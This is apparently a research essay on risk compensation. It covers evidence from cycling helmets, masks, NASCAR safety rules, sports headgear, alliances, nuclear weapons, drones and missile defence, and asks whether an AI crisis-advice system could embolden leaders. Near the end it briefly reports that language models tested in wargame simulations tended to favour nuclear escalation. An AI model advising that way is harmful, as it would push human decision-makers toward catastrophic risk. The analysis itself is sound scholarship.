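Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that sorting the passes into "close" and "not close" had discarded most of the information and left too little data to detect a difference. This objection is reasonable, since only about 110 passes were closer than a metre and the margin of error runs from a 24% fall in the odds of a close pass to a 68% rise. They add that a slightly different definition of "close" would reverse the conclusion. Olivier and Walter's own figures show a significant difference when the limit is 1.5 or 2 metres.

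Olivier and Walter also argued, mistakenly, that Walker's large sample raised the risk of a false positive. A larger sample makes it easier to detect a real difference that is too small to matter, but it doesn't make a false positive more likely.

Drivers passed slightly closer on average when Walker wore a helmet, but it is unclear whether this put him in more danger. Walker and Robinson argue that near misses and collisions lie on a continuum, so if all vehicles shift towards the rider, a few more will hit him. But when Olivier and Walter grouped the passes by distance, they found a significant difference between helmeted and unhelmeted rides only among vehicles that left more than two metres. The helmet may have led drivers who gave Walker plenty of room to give him slightly less, without affecting those who passed close to him. Only 13 vehicles came within 75 centimetres, too few to show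 whether the helmet affected close passes. Both vehicles that came within 50 centimetres did so when he wasn't wearing a helmet.

Walker also knew when he was wearing the helmet. Radun and Lajunen suggest that he could have moved his head more when he wasn't wearing it, as if about to turn, and so prompted drivers to keep away. They call this speculation, but using a different rider who didn't know the hypothesis would have removed the doubt.

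The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute, which Swart founded, quotes a study of electric bicycles that found a much larger gap. Vehicles passed at an average distance of 1.17 metres when the rider wore a helmet and 1.51 metres when he didn't. But the quoted statistics are inconsistent. For a sample of any reasonable size, the test result would correspond to a probability of chance far below the reported 1.9%, so the study only weakly confirms Walker's finding.

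### Standing closer to a mask

A face mask also changes how other people treat the wearer, but it protects them too. They are less likely to catch a disease from someone wearing a mask, so they can stand closer while talking to the wearer without taking on more risk than before.

In the virtual-reality experiment by Aranguren and colleagues, people approaching a character who might be infectious stopped 12 to 18% closer when the character wore a mask. The same researchers also ran a much larger experiment on the streets of Paris in the summer of 2021. An experimenter, with or without a surgical mask, asked for directions while standing one metre from a pedestrian waiting at a red light. The pedestrian could then step closer or move back, and a second experimenter noted the shortest distance between the two. Over more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the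 experimenter wore a mask.

A difference that small could come from the way the researchers measured it. The person noting the distance could see the mask, and had to choose from seven values 10 or 20 centimetres apart. If he favoured the expected answer in a few doubtful cases, the average would move by a centimetre or two. The virtual-reality result is less prone to this error because a computer measured the distances.

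About a quarter of the pedestrians answered questions afterwards. The mask made them 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to think they had little chance of catching COVID-19 from the experimenter if he was infected. Aranguren and colleagues estimate that people who believed this because of the mask came 4 to 15 centimetres closer to him. This fits the idea that people respond to the protection they believe they have.

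The researchers based their conclusion that standing closer doesn't cancel a mask's benefit on a deliberately unfavourable case. They assumed that the mask only halves the risk of infection, that the wearer already stands unusually close to others, and that he moves another 15 centimetres closer because of the mask. The conclusion also depends on how quickly the risk of infection falls with distance, and they had to assume part of that relationship because the data didn't exist.

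Most earlier studies had also found that people come closer to someone in a mask. One found no effect, and another found that people kept further away, possibly because the mask reminded them of the disease. The Paris and virtual-reality experiments can't show whether trust in masks also leads people into crowded shops they would otherwise avoid.

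## Do racing drivers and athletes use protection to compete harder?

Racing drivers who feel better protected have a stronger reason to take more risk than the cyclists in the Norwegian experiments did, because a risky move can win places and points in a race, while the cyclists won nothing by riding downhill faster. Racing drivers also know their equipment better than most commuters do. Officials often make everyone adopt a new device at once, so comparisons from before and after the change aren't skewed by who chooses to use it.

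When all competitors get the same protection, they may also push each other into taking enough extra risk to cancel its benefit. A commuter who speeds gets home earlier whatever other drivers do. If every racing driver goes for narrower gaps, the finishing order may hardly change, but anyone who holds back will lose places.

American stock-car racing provides data with unusually few confounding factors. O'Roark's *Safety at the racetrack* notes that NASCAR, which runs the main series, postpones races when it rains, and that all its drivers are professionals and none are drunk. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) adds that no driver will undo his harness halfway through a race. Researchers therefore avoid the low belt use that makes Peltzman's 1975 results harder to interpret.

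### Safer stock cars and more crashes

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used data from 1972 to 1993 to study how NASCAR drivers responded as their cars became safer. According to Building Speed, they estimated that a 10% improvement in a car's safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, and that injuries still fell.

Suppose 100 drivers would be injured in a season, and a safer car cuts the chance of injury in each accident by 10%. If nobody drove differently, 90 would be injured. If drivers became more reckless and had 2% more accidents, about 92 would be injured, so the recklessness would offset just under 20% of the reduction in injuries.

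The response may be this small because a safer car reduces the risk of injury, but a driver who crashes still wrecks his car and probably loses the race. Racing drivers may also already be so close to the limit that they have little room to take more risk.

Sobel and Nesbit also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that they too had more accidents as their cars became safer. This makes it less likely that a changing mix of drivers explains the result. But the five were getting older, which could also have affected how often they crashed.

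Rule changes are another possible explanation. In 1987 a car at the Talladega track in Alabama destroyed 100 feet of fencing and injured spectators. NASCAR then required restrictor plates, which reduce airflow to the engine, at its two fastest tracks. O'Roark reports that qualifying speeds fell from a peak of nearly 213 miles an hour to just under 187 in 2000 and 2001. Many drivers thought the plates made racing more dangerous for them, and one blamed them for a 2001 crash that eliminated 16 of 43 cars. If he was right, an analysis that ignored the plates could mistake crashes like that one for risk compensation in response to safer cars, when they were caused by a rule that did not make drivers feel safer.

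### The head-and-neck restraint

A more sudden change came in October 2001, when NASCAR made head-and-neck restraints compulsory in its three national series, according to HowStuffWorks. The champion Dale Earnhardt had died at that year's Daytona 500, the fourth death in those series in less than a year. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* explains that all four men died of fractures at the base of the skull, which happen when the belts stop a driver's body but his head keeps moving. The restraint makes the head and body move together, though some drivers had complained that it was bulky and would make it harder to get out of the car.

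*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) used data on individual races to study the effect. Econlib quotes its finding that the restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" while accidents per race rose. Bolder driving therefore cannot have cancelled much of the benefit to the drivers themselves.

Pope and Tollison found that some of the added danger fell on spectators and pit crews, much like the shift in risk from car occupants to pedestrians that Peltzman had reported. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel had called safer race cars "a win-win situation", because fans enjoy accidents and fewer people would get hurt. This view is too optimistic if some of the accidents endanger the fans.

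The restraint became compulsory for all NASCAR drivers at once, so there were no drivers without it to compare them with. Other safety changes came at about the same time. One team owner told NASCAR that his team had improved its seats, headrests and belts the day after Earnhardt's death. Tracks began replacing concrete walls with energy-absorbing barriers in 2002, and all the oval tracks had them by 2005. Drivers may have been responding to all these changes rather than to the restraint alone, which would still be risk compensation.

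The evidence from a 2003 rule change is harder to dismiss. NASCAR stopped drivers from racing back to the finish line after a crash, and let the highest-placed driver who was a lap behind regain that lap. The ban on racing back should have prevented some accidents, but returning the lap may have caused others by giving more drivers a reason to keep fighting for position.

Some people in the sport thought that drivers had become bolder. In 2006 Geoff Smith, the president of Roush Racing, complained of "undeserved complacency" and said that drivers had a false sense of security, according to a news report quoted by Econlib. But crashes had already taken out his own drivers at three races that season, so he was hardly neutral.

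Even with the same equipment, drivers might also have become bolder because they had forgotten the danger or had never seen a colleague killed. Building Speed counted only eight full-time drivers in 2015 who had raced in NASCAR's top series in 2001, the last year in which one of its drivers died.

### A larger response in Formula One

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found a much stronger response among Formula One drivers. It estimated that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 100%. A single racing series has few casualties, though, so the estimate is unlikely to be precise. If the cars also became faster in those years, the added speed could partly explain why casualties did not fall.

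The study also found a stronger response among drivers when it counted only changes in how likely an accident was to kill them. This would be surprising if drivers responded mainly to devices that help them avoid a crash, like better brakes. The head-and-neck restraint, which protects drivers only in a crash, also seems to have made them bolder.

Racing drivers probably notice such protection more than ordinary motorists do, because they crash more often and see their rivals walk away from wrecks. The seat-belt evidence is therefore less reassuring about an AI crisis system that only limits the harm after a confrontation goes wrong. A leader who has seen such a system work several times may respond to it as racing drivers do.

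### Padded headgear

In contact sport, risk compensation would mean harder tackles or more collisions. Young players have told researchers that headgear makes them feel safer and lets them play harder (Willmott, Reyes and colleagues, 2023, *A pilot case crossover study of the use of padded headgear*).

A large Australian trial randomly assigned padded headgear to whole rugby teams. It involved 3,686 boys and young men aged 12 to 21. UNSW's *Padded headgear* announcement, *Padding no protection for players* (2009), reports that the headgear did not reduce concussions or head injuries. A randomised trial of adolescent soccer players also found no apparent effect on concussion, as summarised by Johnson, in *Does soccer headgear reduce the incidence of sport-related concussion?*

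These results do not show directly whether players became bolder. Harder tackling could have cancelled a real benefit, or the headgear could have done nothing while everyone played as before. Laboratory tests support the second explanation, because they have consistently found that the padding absorbs too little of an impact. But if players had become much more reckless in headgear that didn't work, we would expect them to have had more concussions than players without it. The trials are therefore some evidence against a large increase in recklessness, unless many players who were given headgear didn't wear it.

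Willmott and colleagues tested behaviour directly in 40 junior Australian footballers from three teams. The players wore headgear for one randomly chosen half of each match, and the researchers counted collisions on video from 15 matches.

| Contacts | With headgear | Without headgear |
|---|---|---|
| Head or neck, all players | 46 | 44 |
| Body, boys | 530 | 451 |
| Body, girls | 943 | 1,031 |

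The boys had 18% more body contacts when wearing headgear, a statistically significant difference, while the girls had 9% fewer. The researchers called the evidence for risk compensation very weak, and the boys' result may be less reliable than its statistical significance suggests. All 15 boys came from one team, which the researchers watched in only five matches. With an odd number of matches, the boys couldn't wear headgear equally often in first and second halves, so if one half tends to be rougher, that alone could produce a difference. The count also included times when an opponent hit the player, which is weak evidence of how boldly the player was behaving.

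The girls had more contacts in tackles when they wore headgear, as risk compensation would predict, but fewer when players were contesting a loose ball. With so many comparisons and so few players, neither result is much evidence for or against risk compensation.

### Face shields and body checking in ice hockey

The evidence on face protection in ice hockey is also inconclusive. *What evidence supports primary prevention strategies for sport-related concussion?* (Trabelsi, Boukhris and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of earlier research and rated every one critically low in quality. Face shields prevent cuts and broken bones in the face, but the reviews gave mixed results on whether full shields, half shields or no shields were best for avoiding concussion. They don't consistently show that players in shields take enough extra risk to suffer more concussions, but the research is too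 poor to rule this out.

Trabelsi and colleagues also mention a review in which players with custom-made mouthguards had higher odds of concussion than players with other mouthguards. The review suggests overconfidence as a possible reason. But players who have already had a concussion may also be more willing to pay for a custom-made mouthguard. In professional rugby, a concussion in the current or previous season raised the odds of another more than fourfold, according to *Padded headgear does not reduce the incidence of match concussion* (2021).

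Changing the rules of ice hockey seems to work better than adding equipment. One analysis found 58% fewer concussions in youth hockey where leagues restricted body checking (using the body to knock an opponent off the puck). An earlier analysis found no significant effect, but Trabelsi and colleagues give more weight to the newer one, which included more studies and left out the weakest. Unlike a helmet, a ban on a dangerous move directly limits how players can act on any added confidence.

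### Cyclists who overrate their helmets

Even experienced competitors can overestimate how well their equipment protects them. Hardwicke, Baxter and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation into Helmet Use, Perceptions of Sports-Related Concussion*, surveyed 405 competitive cyclists, who had raced for 14 years on average, and reported that 79.5% believed a helmet protects against concussion. Helmets reduce skull fractures and deaths, but the evidence that they prevent concussion is much weaker.

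The 79.5% is probably too high. In the survey, 20.5% answered that a helmet does not protect against concussion, and the researchers seem to have counted everyone else as believing that it does, including anyone who answered "I am unsure". Elsewhere they excluded 89 people who were unsure on this question or a similar one about brain injury. Even if all 89 were unsure about concussion, about 58% of the cyclists believed that a helmet protects against it.

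Their mistake is understandable, because manufacturers advertise helmets as reducing concussion, and 42.5% of the cyclists said that such advertising had influenced what they bought. But in a common American safety test, a helmet dropped from two metres hits a flat surface at 22.5 kilometres an hour, while top professionals race at about 40 on average. Official standards also don't test how well a helmet limits the twisting forces that contribute to concussion.

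Hardwicke and colleagues suggest that cyclists who believe the advertising may take more risks, citing the balloon experiment by Walker and Gamble, who also co-wrote the survey. The survey shows misplaced trust, but it did not measure how anyone rode, so it does not show that this trust made people bolder. Hardwicke and colleagues also worry that a cyclist who hits his head may decide that the helmet "did its job" and keep racing, which would be dangerous even if the helmet had never made him ride faster.

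### Racing and rivalry between governments

Governments in a confrontation, like racing drivers, gain by outdoing a rival, and none wants to be the only one holding back. If two rival governments get AI crisis systems at about the same time, both could press harder without either gaining much, while smaller states bear some of the added danger, as spectators and pit crews did in NASCAR. But racing has officials who can stop the race after a crash and change the rules before the next one, and no one has that authority over governments. Drivers also risk their own lives, while leaders mostly risk other people's, and governments sometimes create danger deliberately to force a concession. NASCAR drivers all know that their rivals wear restraints too, but a government may not know what AI system its rival has or how much the rival trusts it, so it could easily misjudge how far the rival is prepared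 to go.

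## Do governments take more risks when they feel protected?

Governments have long relied on allies and weapons for the kind of safety that an AI crisis system is meant to provide. To see whether protection made governments bolder, political scientists have compared those that had an alliance or nuclear weapons with those that did not. Researchers can't assign alliances or nuclear weapons at random, as the Munich researchers did with brakes, and the governments that expect trouble try hardest to get them. A protected government may therefore get into more disputes because it had more enemies to begin with.

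Most of the statistical studies count militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The usual unit is one pair of states in one year, such as Greece and Turkey in 1974. A large data set has more than half a million of these pair-years, and about 99.5% contain no dispute, so a few pairs with frequent disputes can determine the result.

### Promises of help

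A promise of military help can deter a potential attacker, which would face a stronger defender. But it can also embolden the defender. Knowing that help will come, the defender may refuse a compromise it would otherwise have accepted, or start a dispute itself. This is partly moral hazard, because the ally's soldiers would do part of the fighting.

How an alliance affects a government's risk-taking depends largely on what the ally has promised. In a 2003 study, the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds sorted alliances by their treaty terms. States were less likely to start a dispute with a country whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start one if an ally had promised to join their attack, or if outside powers had promised to stay out of it.

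The increase could mean that such promises embolden governments, or that governments already planning an attack collect them first, as they have good reason to do. The second explanation would match the German cyclists, who seem to put on a helmet because they expect to ride fast.

Defence pacts, which promise help only against an attack, have a better record. *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?*, by Leeds and Jesse Johnson, covered defence agreements around the world from 1816 to 2001. According to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), countries with such pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others.

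This is good evidence that the average defence pact does not greatly embolden the governments it protects. It is weaker evidence that promises of help never embolden anyone, because governments choose their allies. A state known for starting conflicts will struggle to find a partner, so the countries that did get a promise may have been the ones least likely to abuse it.

Treaties can also limit the abuse directly. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) point out that many oblige allies to help only if the other side starts the fighting. A member that attacks first loses its right to that help, so the treaty gives it little reason to become bolder. Benson and colleagues expected treaties without this condition to lead to more aggressive behaviour. Treaties that cover even a pre-emptive strike seem to be associated with more violent conflict, although they also give the other side a reason to strike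 early.

The condition depends on the ally's willingness to enforce it. Both sides in a war usually say that the other started it, and an ally may help a reckless partner anyway because it can't accept the partner's defeat. An AI crisis system would lack even this weak safeguard, because it would work just as well, or as badly, for a government that started a confrontation as for one defending itself.

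Researchers still disagree about whether defensive alliances prevent conflict overall. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers argued that they provoke it, disputing Leeds and Johnson's view that they deter it. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* used a formal model to identify which cases could distinguish the two effects, and found that both teams had included cases that could not. Its reanalysis suggests that alliances deter conflict when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke it only when there is no such history.

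One possible reason is that an old enemy learns nothing new about the signatories' intentions from a pact against it, while a country at peace with them sees such a pact as a threat. If so, some of the provocation comes from a frightened rival rather than a bolder ally, and it is hard to separate the two by counting disputes.

### Nuclear weapons and small wars

The stability-instability paradox is the idea that nuclear weapons make all-out war between two states less likely but smaller conflicts more likely. Glenn Snyder set it out in the 1960s, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. If both governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they have less to fear from launching a border raid or a limited invasion, so they fight more small wars and lose some of the safety they gained from avoiding large ones.

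The argument requires two beliefs that are in tension. The state that starts a small fight must be confident that it will stay small, while its rival must fear nuclear war enough not to respond with full force. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) note in *No paradox here?* that Robert Jervis, one of the main theorists of nuclear deterrence, doubted that an attacker could be sure of keeping the situation under control. If he was right, the fear of losing control should discourage small wars too. An AI crisis system is meant to reduce this fear, so it could make the paradox stronger.

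Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found support for the stability-instability paradox. When both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, the odds of war dropped sharply, but they took more risks in less intense disputes. When only one state had them, disputes and wars became more likely.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, disputed both halves of the paradox. They reproduced Rauchhaus's results with his data and code, then changed the method and found that pairs of nuclear states were neither significantly less likely to fight wars nor more likely to clash at low levels.

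The disagreement about wars came partly from a mistake in Rauchhaus's figures, which implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2013), writing for a London School of Economics blog, attributed the exaggeration to a computational error.

A rough check shows that no data of this kind could support a 2.7-million-fold difference. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 contain 1,115 pair-years in which both states had nuclear weapons. Even if none of those years had seen a war, we could conclude only that the chance of one was probably below about 0.3% a year. That would establish a difference this large only if an ordinary pair of states fought some 7,000 wars a year.

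Bell and Miller also point out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other. Many are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous. Some of the peace that people credit to nuclear weapons would therefore have existed without them.

Findings on small conflicts differ because of how hostile the pairs of states already were before they had nuclear weapons. States with a dangerous enemy are the most likely to build these weapons, and they would keep clashing with that enemy anyway. Once Bell and Miller accounted for how much each pair had fought beforehand, they found little evidence that the weapons had led to more small conflicts.

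In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, the raw comparison between nuclear and non-nuclear pairs of states can be misleading. On their conflict scale, which is based on military hostility and deaths, pairs with two nuclear states averaged 0.25 and pairs with none averaged 0.01. But 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict, and five pairs account for roughly 85% of the total. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter.

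They also object to the comparison group in both studies. A pair such as Botswana and Costa Rica counts as much as India and Pakistan, although the two countries will never go to war with each other or build a bomb. Hundreds of thousands of observations like this make states without nuclear weapons look more peaceful than real rivals would be, and make the results look more precise than they are.

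### Do nuclear states bully weaker ones?

Bell and Miller did find that nuclear weapons emboldened states somewhat when only one state in a pair had them. Such pairs had more low-level conflict, but not more wars. The nuclear states seemed to acquire wider interests and get into disputes with countries they had never fought before, rather than use the bomb as a shield while attacking stronger opponents that had previously deterred them. Bell and Miller's example was Iran, which they thought might use a bomb to extend its influence in the Gulf rather than to confront Israel or the United States.

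This could still be risk compensation. A government that no longer fears invasion can risk making enemies further away, like a driver who sets out on an icy night because he trusts his brakes. But a country whose economy and army are growing may want both a bomb and more influence abroad. In that case, the bomb need not have caused the new disputes.

The finding may also not hold up under better methods. Kyungwon Suh's *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) showed that it relied heavily on including every pair of states and pooling them in one analysis, which can make lasting differences between countries look like an effect of the weapons. When those differences were handled in other ways, the emboldening effect was no longer robust, but the finding that other states were less likely to start disputes with nuclear-armed countries still was.

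In *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, Suh suggests why nuclear weapons could protect a state without making it more aggressive. A threat to use them is easier to believe from a government defending its own territory than from one trying to seize another state's. The protection may therefore be weakest in the confrontations that a bolder leader would want to start.

Suh counted disputes in which a state itself threatened, displayed or used force, but nuclear states may prefer to fight through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies reached mixed results because they overlooked such indirect conflict. When they measured it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it.

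That would fit the paradox well, since arming a rival's enemies is less likely to lead to nuclear war than shooting at its soldiers. But most nuclear states are also large powers with clients in many regions. Even without nuclear weapons, they would often have backed opposite sides in other people's wars, because rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union had many other disputes.

### Three rivalries and their artificial twins

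Bailo and Goldsmith tried to answer the objection about irrelevant pairs by studying only three rivalries. For each, they built an artificial pair that did not have nuclear weapons on both sides. They weighted other pairs with a history of conflict so that the mixture had roughly the same record as the real rivalry before both sides had the bomb. Then they compared the artificial pair with the real rivalry in the period after both rivals had it.

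They also used a model by Robert Powell to predict which rivalries should get worse. In the model, a state that uses more force is more likely to win a limited war, but also more likely to set off a nuclear one. Suppose the weaker of two states cares much more about a disputed province. Without nuclear weapons, the stronger state could answer a raid with its whole army. Nuclear weapons make that response riskier, because it might start a nuclear war over a province the stronger state doesn't value that highly. The weaker state therefore has a better chance of getting away with the raid.

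| Rivalry | When both had the bomb | Predicted change in conflict | Result compared with the artificial pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | more | clearly more |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | more | less |
| China and India | 1988 | less | about the same, near zero |

Only India and Pakistan behaved as the paradox predicts, and scholars have studied them so much partly because they seem to fit it. The comparison is also less reliable than it looks, because the artificial pair is 57% Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979. Their calm in the 1990s is poor evidence of what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons. An insurgency in Kashmir, which Bailo and Goldsmith date to 1987, had also begun before nuclear weapons are supposed to have had an effect.

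If nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan, the result was more frequent conflict rather than deadlier wars. The wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more soldiers than the 1999 war, but the scale gives the same top score for deaths to any conflict that kills at least 1,000. The average rose after 1990 largely because the fighting became more continuous.

The two rivalries that did not fit also have problems. India and China largely settled a border dispute in 1988, the year India is supposed to have acquired the bomb, and the settlement could have hidden an emboldening effect. It is at least as likely that there was no such effect, because by then neither government cared very much about the border. The model in *Notes on risk compensation* would also predict no effect, since a leader with little to gain from pressing harder has no reason to give up the safety his protection provides.

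The data on North Korea and the United States covered only four years after 2006. In the last of those years, the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank, almost certainly after an attack by a North Korean submarine, and 46 sailors died. The analysis included only North Korean and American losses, so it left out these deaths. If the bomb made North Korea bolder towards South Korea, the analysis would mostly have missed it, just as a study of drivers' deaths would miss pedestrians killed by drivers.

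### Drones and the cost of losing one

A government that sends a drone instead of a crewed aircraft risks losing a machine but not a pilot. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who thinks this makes leaders more willing to send drones into disputes, but also less likely to retaliate when a rival shoots one down. If he is right, drones would cause more confrontations but make each one less dangerous.

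Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the second part of this argument by having national security professionals work through a crisis in which a rival had shot down an aircraft. Some groups lost a drone and others a crewed aircraft. He then checked the results with a survey experiment. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave there, reports that none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

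Wargames usually involve few teams, so a split between all teams in one group and none in the other probably overstates the true difference. Players also don't have to face a dead pilot's family or an angry electorate, but those pressures would push a real leader further towards avenging a pilot, so their absence is a poor reason to doubt that drones make restraint easier.

The games are weaker evidence on whether leaders send drones more readily, because the comparison starts after an aircraft has gone down. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent. His evidence also includes surveys and archival case studies, according to the Center for International Policy's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*. Outside experiments, selection is again a problem, because governments more inclined to use force have more reason to buy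 drones.

Governments' greater readiness to take risks when they have drones is mostly risk compensation, though the Boston University report calls it a moral hazard, because drones reduce a government's own losses without passing them to anyone else.

Whether drones reduce escalation overall depends on how much more often governments use them. Suppose a government flies 100 crewed missions a year near a rival's border, loses two aircraft and retaliates once. It then switches to drones and flies 300 missions a year. It loses 12 drones, because it sends them into more dangerous places and the rival worries less about shooting them down. To retaliate no more often than before, it can respond to only one of those 12 losses.

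The wargames suggest that it might well do so. But a drone makes restraint easier because both sides can see that nobody died. An AI crisis system that only gives advice does not reduce the loss, so it would have to persuade an angry leader to hold back after people had been killed.

### Missile defence and Gentzel's argument

Missile defence resembles a seat belt in that it can reduce the damage once an attack has begun. It could also tempt a government to press its rivals harder. Matthew Gentzel discusses both possibilities in a 2023 article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A defence might let a government refrain from retaliating after a small or accidental launch. But a large and reliable one could make a first strike more attractive, because the attacker could shoot down the enemy missiles that survived it.

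Gentzel cites the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited missile defences. Russia, China and North Korea then raced to deploy new weapons designed to get past such defences. This is evidence of how rivals respond to protection, and their response may cancel some of that protection, but it does not show that the United States became bolder. To show that, a study would have to find that governments pressed harder in disputes after acquiring missile defences than similar governments without them.

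Gentzel asks more broadly whether any attempt to make nuclear war less likely can succeed if leaders respond by taking more risks. Some experts think many such attempts are essentially hopeless, citing models in which the risk of accidental escalation doesn't depend on technology or on how the weapons are controlled. This view amounts to risk homeostasis applied to governments. Gentzel rejects it and uses research on safety rules to work out when compensation should be weak.

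He expects little compensation when leaders don't notice that the risk has fallen. A government could keep its plans for calming a crisis secret, so that its rival can't exploit them. Even a visible change may go unnoticed for a while, because large bureaucracies have limited attention and react slowly. But secrets can frighten a rival who suspects they exist.

Leaders also have less reason to take extra risks when a measure protects people they don't care about. For example, replacing very large warheads with smaller, more accurate ones might mean that far fewer foreign civilians die in a war, without making the leaders who made the change feel any safer. But Gentzel recognises the danger that a government may be quicker to attack if it expects to do less unintended harm.

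Finally, people can't compensate for added safety if they have no way to take more risk. Gentzel thinks heads of state are rarely in that position. Without strong international institutions or firm limits at home, they have many ways to take more risk. A leader who can't safely invade a neighbour can arm rebels there, build new weapons or make larger demands. Control is easier further down the chain of command, where secure command systems can stop a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon.

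These conditions closely match Hedlund's rules for road safety, and leaders do badly on most of them. But the freedom to take more risk is only one condition. A head of government may have dozens of ways to exploit a safer situation and not want to use any of them. Gentzel mentions that some responses would be very inconvenient for a leader or would clash with the leader's ideology.

He calls the stability-instability paradox "well-evidenced", which is more confident than the statistical studies justify. He also gives the example of China, which has opposed some measures to reduce the risk of war because it sees them as guardrails for provocative behaviour. A rival that believes such measures will embolden the other side has a reason to reject them, whether or not that belief is correct.

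Gentzel also describes a delayed form of emboldenment. If negotiators always find a way for a leader to back down without embarrassment, later leaders may take similar risks in the hope of escaping the consequences. An AI system that was good at finding ways to back down could therefore help end one crisis but make later ones more likely. A study that followed each crisis only to its end would record the benefit but miss this later effect.

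The historical record is little help in estimating the size of the offset for nuclear war. Gentzel notes that a yearly risk of 2% and one of 0.1% could look the same in history. If the risk had been 2% in each of the 78 years from 1945 to 2023, there would have been about a 21% chance of no nuclear war. At 0.1%, the chance would have been about 92%. So if a safety measure had cut the risk twentyfold, we might not be able to tell whether leaders had cancelled most of that cut by taking more risks.

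### How large is the effect?

None of this research gives an offset like those for seat belts, because nobody has a good estimate of how much safer an ally or nuclear weapons would make a government that did not change its behaviour. The evidence that drones make leaders readier to act is plausible but not very precise, and there is stronger evidence that leaders show restraint after losing a drone. The argument that missile defence emboldens its owner is not backed by a measured effect.

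The average effect of defence pacts and nuclear weapons on direct aggression looks small, and it may be zero. If protection usually made governments much more aggressive, the effect should be visible in nearly two centuries of defence pacts. But the average could easily hide a strong effect on a few governments, especially those that want something from a neighbour and have held back mainly out of fear. Pakistan may be one of them. Protection also seems especially likely to embolden governments when a treaty has no conditions or when they fight through proxies, but there is still too little evidence in those cases to say by how much.

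## Has anyone shown that AI assistance makes decision-makers bolder?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether leaders take more risks because they trust an AI system to contain a confrontation. Researchers have studied related questions, mostly with students, cadets and members of the public. In the closest study, people gambled further when a warning system became more reliable, but stopped sooner when a computer took over part of the task. Better-known tests put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. These tests help researchers judge how much protection an AI crisis system might give, but they can't show how a human leader would respond to having one.

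### What governments use now

Most military AI in use helps armed forces find and strike targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment*, the American Maven Smart System gave commanders in the war against Iran information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Earlier, twenty people in an American corps had used it to match a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. Ukraine uses software that combines battlefield data and recommends actions, and Israel has used AI to suggest targets in Gaza. Most military decision-support systems are still in development.

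Less is publicly known about AI advice on strategy. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* gives the example of American officers in Europe giving a language model data on Russian troop movements and asking it how to deter an attack. Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and war at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that chatbots already advise human strategists. Axios also reported an agreement to use xAI's Grok model in classified American systems.

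*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep that promise and still base the decision on an AI forecast. Andrew Fishberg, in a chapter of Ahmed, Badu and colleagues' *On the Horizon* (2025), expects AI to enter nuclear command somewhere and thinks the open questions are who will adopt it, when and how far. He argues that good average performance is not enough where a single error could be catastrophic.

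### Would a leader feel protected?

A system that warns a leader against a dangerous move is more like brakes or driver assistance than a seat belt, because it helps prevent the accident rather than limit the injuries. The Munich taxi drivers responded to better brakes by driving more aggressively, but they could feel the brakes work every day, while a leader would have few crises in which to see whether the warnings work.

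Hedlund's first condition is that people notice the protection. Whether a leader does depends on the system. A head of government would notice a crisis-management system he had ordered, but he may never see the targeting software his forces use.

The second condition is that the protection affects the leader, for instance by making him feel safer. Faster targeting might not do this even if he knew about it, because it makes an attack easier to carry out but doesn't make a wider war less likely. It could still make him bolder by making his army stronger, but that boldness wouldn't come from trusting that the war can be contained.

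People can choose differently when they believe an AI has predicted their choice. In two experiments with 200 and 601 people, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested whether participants would give up a guaranteed reward. The odds that they did so were 3.39 times as high when they believed an AI had made a prediction as when they believed the outcome was random. Predictions from human experts had a somewhat larger effect in a related test, so the effect isn't specific to AI. Participants were also responding to the AI's supposed ability to predict their choices, and nobody had told them it would keep them safe.

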